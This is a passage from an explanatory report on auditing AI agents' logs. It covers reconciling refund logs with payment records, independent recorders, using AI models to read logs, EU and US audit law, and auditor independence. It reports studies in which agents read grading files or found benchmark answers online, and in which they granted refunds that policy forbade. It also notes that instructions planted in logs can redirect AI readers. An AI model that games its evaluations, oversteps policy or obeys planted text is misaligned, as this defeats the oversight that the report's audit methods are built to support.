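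For refunds, the auditor can check the log against a second record, which the payment processor keeps for its own business. Suppose the agent's log lists 10,000 refunds for June, and the list the auditor gets directly from the processor contains 10,012 payments. To reconcile the two, the auditor pairs each log entry with one payment by correlation identifier, order and amount, then lists the entries without a payment and the payments without an entry.

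The difference of 12 is only the smallest possible number of missing entries. If five of the logged refunds never reached the processor, the log lacks 17 payments:

10,012 − (10,000 − 5) = 17

Equal totals would not prove the log accurate either, because it could contain five false refunds and omit five real ones. The auditor must also compare the amounts within each pair, or a refund that the harness logged as 34 euros but the processor paid as 340 would count as a match.

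In the simplest case, all 10,000 logged refunds have a payment, and exactly 12 payments are left over. If both records cover the same account and dates, the 12 payments prove that the agent's log is not a complete list of refunds from that account. They don't prove that the agent made the payments, that anyone deleted log entries, or that any payment broke R-4. To find out, the auditor has to investigate each one, and might find this:

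| Payments | What the auditor finds | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent requested them late on 31 May, and they are in its log for that month | The records date them differently, and nothing is missing |
| 4 | Each has the same order and amount as a logged refund a few seconds earlier | The harness probably repeated the request after a timeout, so four customers got their money twice |
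| 2 | An employee made them on the processor's website | They fall outside a claim about the agent |
| 3 | The request used the agent's credential, but no log contains it | The agent's log is incomplete |

The four repeated payments may also matter for R-4. If the agent paid 120 euros twice on one order, the order's total is 240 euros, which is above the limit. The R-4 script would have missed this if it had used only the agent's log, where the order's total is 120.

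Suppose one of the last three payments was for 340 euros and the complete approval log contains no approval for it. As with the unlogged fourth email in Zhao's example, the auditor needs evidence of who sent the request before reporting that the agent broke R-4. The credential is strong evidence but not proof, because an employee or another program could have used a copy. The processor may also have recorded the network address the request came from. The payment already contradicts the separate claim that the log contains every refund made with the agent's credential.

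Comparing the two lists can't reveal an event missing from both, so they could match perfectly and still be incomplete. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and its log omits the refusal, the processor has nothing to record. To test refusals, an auditor would need a different independent record, perhaps an outside email provider's copies of customers' messages.

### Recording the machine or the service

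Some logs are accurate but too coarse to show everything an agent did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in an isolated machine and records its system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. In one run, an agent checked a bibliography with a short program that looked up seven titles. The agent's log listed this as one action, but the system-call record showed 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications. Similarly, an agent's log might have a single entry for a script that makes dozens of payments.

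Bühler and colleagues also studied 88 task-model pairs in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 16, two of the researchers found activity unrelated to the task, and in 6 the agent had read the files used to grade it. The tests of the final result detected none of this. The finding comes from a single harness, Codex, and depends partly on the researchers' judgement of what counts as unrelated, though they disagreed on only two pairs.

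A record of system calls is good at showing that something happened but may not show what it meant. An auditor could see that the refund agent contacted the processor, but encryption would normally hide the amount. Bühler and colleagues also tested rules that raise an alert when an agent does something harmful. The rules caught 14 of 18 attacks. They missed the other four because in each the agent had changed a setting in a folder where it was allowed to write, and the harm would have come only later.

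The retailer could switch off a recorder that runs on its own machines. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the outside service write the record instead. When an agent calls the service, the service signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The agent and the company that runs it can't forge a receipt because they don't have the service's signing key.

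The design has several gaps, most of which Figuera acknowledges. An agent that acts without calling a participating service produces no receipts, so its record looks the same as that of an agent that did nothing. A service could also collude with the operator and sign false receipts. And a public log that holds twenty receipts might return only ten, all of which would pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or having services publish to several logs.

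The receipts contain a fingerprint of each request instead of the request itself. To test R-4, an auditor would have to get the amount from another record and use the fingerprint to confirm it. If the retailer being audited owns the agent, the auditor would also need the retailer's help to decrypt the receipts.

The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera reports that none had adopted the design. Payment processors, banks and email providers already keep records for their own purposes, so an agent that moves money is probably easier to audit than one that only edits documents on the operator's own servers.

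### Cost and privacy

Keeping a second record takes little computing power. Dai and colleagues built a recorder of model traffic that added about one millisecond per call. Their ledger used 2.78 times as much storage as the logs it checked, rather than the 1.08 times it needed in principle, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each version. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from their recorder, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one. Figuera's receipts each take about half a millisecond to create and occupy 467 bytes.

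Labour probably costs more. Someone has to install the recorders before the period under audit, revise the rules when the log format changes, and investigate every mismatch. A computer could check the 10,012 payments for matches in seconds, but a person might need days to explain the 12 left unmatched.

The privacy risk can be high because a full record of model traffic contains every customer message and all the account data that the agent looked up. A second copy is another target for intruders and another place where the retailer has to erase data when a customer asks. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that such logs can retain sensitive content and identifiers that link records to a person. It recommends controlling access, limiting retention and collecting as little data as possible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each group access only to what it needs, so that a customer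 could see the action that concerned them but not those that concerned other people.

As with the log itself, the retailer could store readable versions of the fields that R-4 needs, but only a fingerprint of the customer's message. The auditor could then check whether a message in the log matches what the recorder captured, but if it didn't match, the auditor could not find out what had changed.

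## Can the auditor use AI to read the logs?

The auditor can use AI to read the logs, mainly to decide which ones a person should read. The R-4 script can't check whether a customer gave an acceptable reason for a refund, and a person could read only a sample of the 14,000 conversations. An AI model can read all of them, but it will miss some problems and report others that don't exist, so the auditor has to measure how often it makes each kind of error.

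Many agents' logs are much longer than a refund conversation. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times and collected over 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, an average of about 115,000 per run. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, cite test runs that used 100 million to 1 billion tokens on a single task.

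### A procedure for reading with a model

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe current practice at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and at several other organisations. Adapted to the refund audit, the procedure would be:

1. Write down the question and the rules for answering it. "Was this refund justified?" is too vague. "Before payment, did the customer give one of the reasons listed in the refund policy?" is better, especially with examples of messages that do and don't count.
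2. Read some logs by hand and revise the rules where they don't fit. Then fix them.
3. Run the model over every log. It should explain its answer, quote the passage it relied on and give the passage's location.
4. Use a script to look up each quotation, and send back any answer whose quotation isn't in the log.
5. Have people review every flagged log and a random sample of the others, without knowing which are which.
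6. Report the question, the model version, the false alarms and the estimated number of missed cases.

A keyword search costs less than having an AI read the logs, but it easily misses things. When Dubois and colleagues looked for agents that had refused a task, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few of them, because models refuse in many ways.

The script in step 4 can show that a quotation exists, but not that it supports the answer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader called Sauron that also tests whether the quotation supports the answer. Sauron compares exact values mechanically and sends any claim that needs interpretation to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited passage. Removing these checks cut Sauron's cost by 40% and lowered its F1 score, which accounts for both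 missed cases and false alarms, from 0.96 to 0.93.

The wording of the question may matter more. Sauron's judgements of an AI assistant's work differed from those of human graders in 65 of 2,586 cases, and all but three of the differences concerned how to read the criterion. Most often, Sauron had applied it too literally.

### Estimating the missed cases

Suppose the model flags 400 of the 14,000 refund conversations, and people confirm that 240 of those refunds had no acceptable reason. They also read 300 conversations chosen at random from the 13,600 that the model didn't flag, and find three more such refunds. The auditor then estimates:

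missed cases = 3 ÷ 300 × 13,600 = 136

share caught = 240 ÷ (240 + 136) = 64%

Each conversation in the random sample stands for about 45 others. An auditor who forgot this would count 240 cases caught and three missed, and report that the model caught 99% of the cases.

The estimate is still rough because it depends on only three cases. With 95% confidence, the model missed between about 28 and 394 unjustified refunds, so it caught between 38% and 90% of all unjustified refunds. If people read 1,200 unflagged conversations and found 12 cases, that range would narrow to about 50–77%.

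Mohl and colleagues used the same kind of weighting. They wanted about 100 confirmed problems of each type so they could measure how many their readers caught, but they had trouble finding enough. If one log in ten contains a problem, finding 100 requires reading about 1,000 logs.

### What model readers have found

Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to search for failures and shortcuts in 2,184 logs of agents working on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents had taken actions that would have been costly in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. The researchers also found that an agent supplied with a customer-service benchmark had real test questions among its worked examples. They had to discard that agent's results, after spending about $1,000 on it.

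People checked samples of the flagged logs for three of the questions and confirmed 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. They didn't check unflagged logs, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to study an airline customer-service benchmark, then checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including expected answers that contradicted the airline's own policy. Without those 25, the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

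They also counted how often a simulated customer persuaded an agent to grant a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo granted these about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two scored similarly on the benchmark. A payment processor's list would not reveal this kind of breach, because the payment looks normal.

Mohl and colleagues, who included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, checked unflagged logs. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for four flaws in benchmarks and compared the results with human judgements.

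| Flaw | Caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Caught by at least one | Sound logs that at least one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% |

These figures are imprecise. For broken tools, GPT-5.4 could have caught anywhere from 42% to all of the cases. The human graders also saw the models' answers, which may have influenced their grades. But the differences between rows suggest that an auditor can't apply an error rate measured on one question to another question.

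The models raised some false alarms because they lacked background information. For example, they reported missing software packages as a fault in a benchmark that leaves them out on purpose. A reader of refund logs would need the full refund policy, including any unwritten exceptions that staff apply.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After finding a breach, the auditor may want to know where it began. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work this out. Human experts marked 841 errors in 148 agent logs, and models had to give the location and type of each one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for only 11% of the errors.

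By October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues had much better results on the same logs with GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared Sauron with a simpler method in which the model reads each log once.

| | One reading | Sauron |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks: location right | 55% | 73% |
| Research tasks: location and type right | 22% | 44% |
| Programming tasks: location right | 21% | 43% |
| Programming tasks: location and type right | 4% | 10% |

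A related test is to find the single step that made failure inevitable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Their best method for reading a log identified the responsible agent or component in 65.9% of the runs and the exact step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs that each agent had received, the method found the exact step in only 19%. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the original 30.3% only to 33.3%. In these tests the method had the right answer to each task, which an auditor often won't have. Without the answer, the best log-reading method found the exact step in 26.1% of the runs.

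An answer that names the wrong step may still be close enough to help the auditor. In *DeFA* (2026), a basic method found the exact step in 22–27% of cases but came within three steps in about 60%.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent and could confirm such a step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing, and the researchers labelled the point where it gave up, which is usually at the end. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67–96% of the time in their tests, so a high score doesn't prove that a model understood the log.

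For R-4, the auditor doesn't need a model to locate the failure, because the payment and the missing approval already establish the breach. A person can use the model's answer only as a lead on where to look for the cause.

### When the reader resembles the agent

If the refund agent runs on a vendor's model and the auditor uses the same model to read its logs, the audit may be too lenient. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models tend to prefer text they wrote. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Dubois and colleagues warn that the size of the bias varies with the data, so an auditor has to measure it on the logs being audited.

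Shared mistakes could do more harm than favouritism. Suppose a customer writes "I'll send it back if it doesn't fit", and the agent wrongly treats this as a return and pays a refund. An AI reader built on the same model may make the same mistake and accept the refund. It would then tend to miss exactly the breaches the agent commits. The human review of unflagged logs would still give a fair estimate of how many breaches the AI reader missed, provided the reviewers don't rely on the model.

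Using the audited party's hosted model also gives that party some control over the audit. It might see the auditor's questions, and it could change the model partway through. It could do so without intending to affect the audit, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice and kept the same name.

The log can also influence any model that reads it. Dubois and colleagues report that models sometimes start doing the task described in a log instead of grading the log. A dishonest operator might exploit this by planting instructions to the model in the agent's messages. The auditor should clearly mark where the log begins and ends, and search it for text addressed to a reader.

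### Choosing and testing the readers

Using models from two vendors helps if they miss different cases. In the table of benchmark flaws, GPT-5.4 missed 30% of the cases in which the agent could see the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 58%. If their misses were unrelated, both models would have missed the same 17% or so of cases (0.30 × 0.58). They both missed the same 25%, which suggests that they tend to overlook some of the same cases, though the samples were small. For broken tools, the expected and actual overlap were both 22%. For guessing, the second model caught no additional cases.

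The second model also adds false alarms. If 17% of the sound refund conversations were flagged by at least one model, people would have to review about 2,300 of them unnecessarily. The auditor could review only the conversations that both models flag, but in Mohl and colleagues' tests that rule caught only 10–52% of the problems.

An auditor can instead download an open-weight model and run it. The vendor then can't see the questions or change the model, customers' messages stay on the auditor's machines, and someone else can repeat the reading years later. The auditor has to pay for hardware and staff. Accuracy may not suffer much. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), six models tried to locate the critical step of a failed run, with credit for answers up to three steps early. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 44.1%, compared with 43.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 40.1% for GPT-5.4. A model from another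 company isn't necessarily independent, because its developers may have trained it on text from the audited vendor's model.

The auditor can also use seeded errors to test a reader, as with the R-4 script. Sauron caught 97% of planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of matching logs without a planted fault. But planted errors can be unrealistically easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple program on the words in each step. On two sets of logs, it found the planted error 95–100% of the time by looking at each step's reasoning on its own. On a third set, a similar program found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones.

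Real breaches from earlier audits make better tests than invented ones. If the auditor has too few, people who handle refunds could write more, and the auditor could reword other parts of the logs so that the planted text doesn't stand out. The auditor should report the test result separately from the estimate based on unflagged logs, because the AI may do well on planted breaches and badly on real ones.

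The human review will probably cost more than the model. Sauron's 2,586 judgements cost about $298, or 12 cents each. At that rate, asking one question about each of 14,000 refunds would cost roughly $1,600. If a person needs ten minutes per conversation, reviewing 400 flagged and 300 unflagged conversations takes about 117 hours. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the model changes, so an auditor who switches to a better model halfway through has to repeat much of the human review.

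## Who gives auditors the records, and who pays the auditors?

Auditors can test only the records they are given, and most of those records are on computers owned by the audited party or its suppliers. A law, a contract or a court order may oblige a company to provide them. For the refund agent, the contract matters most, because none of the new AI laws requires anyone to log refunds. In most existing schemes, the audited company also chooses and pays the auditor. In a randomised trial in India, this arrangement produced largely false reports.

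### The logging duties in the EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants and scoring people's credit. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift. A refund agent fits neither annex, so a better example here is an agent that sorts job applications, which falls under Annex III.

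The Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains these duties:

- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19:** the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6):** the deployer must do the same with the logs under its own control.
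- **Article 21:** if a public authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give it access to those logs. The authority must treat them as confidential.

None of these duties applies yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that a late amendment moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for Annex I products start on 2 August 2028, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in national governments' preparations as reasons for making changes.

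*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment also moved the machinery law to Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section, and Article 12, which requires logging, isn't one of them. Cars were already in Section B, so the logging duty would not directly cover a driver-assistance system like the one in the Tesla case.

### What the Act leaves open

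Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but mostly doesn't specify their contents. They must record events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, and to monitoring by the provider after release and by the deployer during use. The Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

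Zhao points out that for every other use, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Suppose an employer states that a recruiter reviews every rejection before the agent sends it. A log of rankings, errors and software updates might well satisfy Article 12, but without an entry for each review, an auditor couldn't tell from the log whether the claim was true.

Article 12 also doesn't require logs to show whether they were edited later. Article 15 requires resilience against tampering by unauthorised third parties, which does little to stop a provider from editing its own log.

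Six months can be too short a time to keep a log. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant on 10 January, and she hears in April that it rejected nearly everyone over 50. She complains to the national authority, which asks the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, to take the case. The AI Office has up to four months to reply, so its answer could come in August, a month after the employer was free to delete the log. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but to be sure of saving this log, it would have to issue the order by early July.

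It can also inspect premises, demand explanations of a system and appoint outside auditors to assist it. But these powers cover only some systems, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

The articles on logs give no right of access to a private auditor or to the applicant. She has other routes, all narrower:

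- Under Article 86 of the Act, she can ask the employer to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects her.
- Under the GDPR, she can ask for her own personal data and for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't simply refuse by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two interests.
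- If a defective product injures someone or damages property, the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive counts software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026, but it wouldn't help with a lost job or an unpaid refund.

The first two routes give the applicant information about her own case, but an auditor needs every applicant's entries to test whether the agent treated older applicants differently.

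An auditor hired by the deployer is in a better position. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. But a deployer whose agent runs on the vendor's servers may control no logs. The retailer in the refund example should therefore negotiate a purchase contract that gives it the raw log with every field, a description of the format, a retention period longer than the time in which customers can complain, and permission to pass the log and the description to an auditor.

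### Standards for logging

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail missing from Article 12, but they are late. The two relevant ones are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that builds on it and is written for the AI Act.

In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone to national standards bodies for comment. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a list from Luxembourg's government, still showed both as under development. The project page for *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body, now cites the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that it is finished or nearly so, and lists the European adoption of that text as a final draft.

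The other standard is further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18229-1, carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard yet. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. To save time, the European bodies may skip the final vote if the comment round goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The drafters would then address the comments in the next version, so the first published version could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

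According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard after publication and, if satisfied, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard can claim a presumption that it complies with the Act only after that citation.

The drafts would help an auditor in some ways. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, reports that the international draft calls for logging failed operations, retries, fallbacks and interventions by people. In the earlier example, a refund agent that logged all of this would have recorded the retries in which it skipped approval. But the draft sets no fixed format, so each vendor's log will still need its own parser. It also lets outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and deletion, and it gives no one a right to access.

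### Audits of AI developers in US states

In 2026 three US states passed laws on outside audits of AI. Only Illinois requires a company to have one.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the requirement applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the act every year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York already had similar laws on frontier models, but neither requires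 a yearly audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The public gets a redacted report. The auditor examines the developer's conduct under the act, such as whether it published a plan for catastrophic risks and followed it. The audit does not include retesting the decisions of a customer's refund agent.

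Some of this work will still require logs. Under the act, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. To check whether a developer met the 72-hour deadline, an auditor has to establish when the incident happened and when staff learned of it. As with the refund log, an auditor can't tell from the developer's own list of incidents whether the list is complete.

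The other two states are preparing for audits that someone else may order. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California passed two laws. One directs a state agency to convene groups to write standards for auditors, and the other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering an audit. Virginia asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on several of them, sees these measures as a foundation for third-party audits. So far, none of them gives auditors any records.

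New York City's 2021 law requiring yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools shows how an audit duty can fail. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology judges that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits for only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does.

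### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the closest thing in force to a compulsory audit of decision logs. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether they meet their duties under the act. One duty is to give users a reason when the platform removes their posts. Software makes many of those decisions, so an auditor who tests compliance will need records of them.

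As written, the rules give auditors broad access. The platform must provide all relevant data, let the auditor into its premises, and answer questions. It may remove confidential information from what it publishes, but the auditor may still see that information.

The platform picks the auditor, but the article also restricts the relationship between them. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any in the 12 months after it. No auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result.

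### Who chooses and who pays

The arrangements differ more than the word "independent" suggests:

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, frontier developers | The developer | The developer |
| Digital Services Act, large platforms | The platform | The platform |
| AI Act, outside assessment before release, for systems that the AI Office supervises | The Commission | The provider, directly |
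| AI Act, auditors assisting the AI Office | The AI Office | The AI Office, which can reclaim its costs where a company did not comply |

The first two would reach level 2 of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of auditor independence. Under the third, the provider pays the assessor but the Commission chooses it, so the provider can't reward a lenient assessor with next year's contract.

Supporters of company-paid audits argue that auditors will be honest to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved false accounts for the energy company Enron and was destroyed when the fraud came out. The example also supports the opposing view, because the risk of ruin didn't stop the firm from approving the accounts.

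### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. The Indian state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to get a yearly audit from a private firm, which each plant hired and paid. With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took 473 such plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010. Under the new system:

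1. the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
2. a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
3. other technicians measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again
4. in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (the dust and soot from a chimney). Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. The reported readings clustered just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

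Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers randomly chose which plants got which system and could compare the reports with real measurements. But the trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show whether randomly assigning auditors would have worked without the repeat measurements, or whether a central fund would have worked if plants still chose the auditor.

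### How far pollution audits resemble log audits

The incentives are similar. A retailer that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next year, and R-4, like a pollution limit, has a pass-fail threshold. An auditor that wants to keep the client might leave split refunds out of its test or settle for a sample of 60.

Repeat checks would be easier for logs than for chimney emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so a second reading may differ from an honest first one. A log copy with a recorded fingerprint doesn't change, and a second analyst who runs the same script on it should get the same result. If a regulator rechecked a random fifth of all audits, a firm that falsified one audit would have an 80% chance of avoiding a recheck. A firm that falsified ten would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of having none of them rechecked.

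Evidence from logs is harder to trust, however, because the auditor usually starts from data that the audited party produced. In Gujarat the auditor could measure the smoke at the chimney, whatever the plant wrote down. The reform there removed a reason for auditors to lie, but it would not help an honest auditor with incomplete records, so whoever does the recheck should also get the payment processor's list.

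Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, believes an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* That is a high standard for a test of R-4, which mostly needs someone who can write a script and read a data format. For audits of frontier developers, the pool may be too small for a lottery, and a new auditor would have to learn a complicated system each year. A regulator could choose auditors for three years at a time instead.

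None of these arrangements funds an audit for an individual customer. Someone who disputes a 340-euro refund won't spend thousands of euros on an auditor, so she depends on a regulator, a consumer group or a joint lawsuit.

### The dispute over access

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold raw logs. An entry may include the agent's standing instructions, such as to accept any damage claim under 30 euros without a photograph. A customer who learned this could repeatedly file false claims below that amount. Logs can also contain passwords and internal network addresses that would help an intruder. The customers whose messages are in the log never agreed to show them to an auditor, and the GDPR requires a company to share no more personal data than is necessary for the purpose.

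Auditors can't check removals they can't see. A program that removes secrets is still an extraction program, so it can go wrong in the same ways as Fujitsu's. Whoever supplies the records could also hide an embarrassing entry by labeling it confidential.

Both positions appeared in the response to a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk staff and a right to publish. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question". Both also feared that evaluators would come to see the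 company's staff as friends if they shared an office.

Chiodo's demand seems too strict for security details such as passwords, which there is no good reason to publish. A better safeguard would be to let the auditor see everything, limit only what the auditor publishes, and have someone outside the company settle disputes over redactions. The Digital Services Act provides for the access and the limits on publication, but not for an outsider to settle disputes.

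Chiodo also argued that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. This is plausible for questions about how a company manages risk, but mostly wrong for R-4, because a script can read a million entries in minutes. The auditor will still want an engineer to explain unusual entries.

There is much less conflict once the claim to be tested is settled. To test R-4, the auditor needs every refund but only a few fields of each: the order number, amount, times, approval and identifiers. The retailer can keep the agent's instructions and the customers' messages. The auditor's copy must include the sequence numbers, because their absence hid the duplicates in the Horizon extracts.

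Removing columns prevents an auditor from recomputing the fingerprints in a hash chain if each one covers a whole entry. The harness can avoid this by hashing each field separately, with a random value added to short fields, and chaining those hashes, but the vendor has to build this in before the period under audit.

### Between an export and a full copy

When an audit needs sensitive fields, several arrangements let the auditor use them without taking them away, but each makes the auditor depend on someone else.

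| Arrangement | How it works | What the auditor still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Coded data | The retailer replaces names and card numbers with consistent codes | The program that made the replacements |
| On-site review | The auditor reads the raw log at the retailer's office and takes only notes away | The retailer's choice of what to load, and its machine |
| Neutral custodian | A third party holds the full copy and runs the auditor's queries | The custodian's skill and honesty, and whoever pays it |
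| Sealed environment | The auditor's script runs where nobody can read the raw data, and only the results come out | The data that went in, and the maker of the chip |

The codes must be consistent, or the auditor can't see that refunds for ten customers went to the same card. On-site review makes later disputes difficult to settle, because the auditor has no copy to go back to. Before leaving, the auditor should at least record a fingerprint of the data.

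The sealed environment is the newest of these. Some processors can isolate a program so that even the machine's owner can't read its memory, and can sign a statement of which program ran. For R-4, it could work like this:

1. The auditor writes the script, the retailer reads it, and both record its fingerprint.
2. They agree on the output: the number of refunds in each category, their total value, and the order numbers of any breaches.
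3. The retailer loads the raw log, and the payment processor sends its list directly. Both encrypt their data so that only the sealed program can read it.
4. The script runs, and the chip signs the script's fingerprint together with fingerprints of the inputs and the result.
5. Both sides receive the result at the same moment.

The second step prevents the retailer from blocking an unwelcome result by calling it confidential, and the auditor from publishing customers' messages. The fifth step prevents the retailer from running the test privately, correcting the log and then rerunning the test, provided the retailer anchored the log beforehand.

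The chip's signature proves which program ran on which data, but not that the data was complete. Researchers have also broken the isolation of several such chips, often with physical access to the machine, so the retailer shouldn't host it.

A sealed script also handles unexpected data poorly. If it can't parse 300 lines, the agreed output may be only the number 300, so the auditor can't tell whether those lines are blank or contain the refunds that matter. The auditor could let the script count everything in the sealed environment, then read those 300 lines on a screen at the retailer's office.
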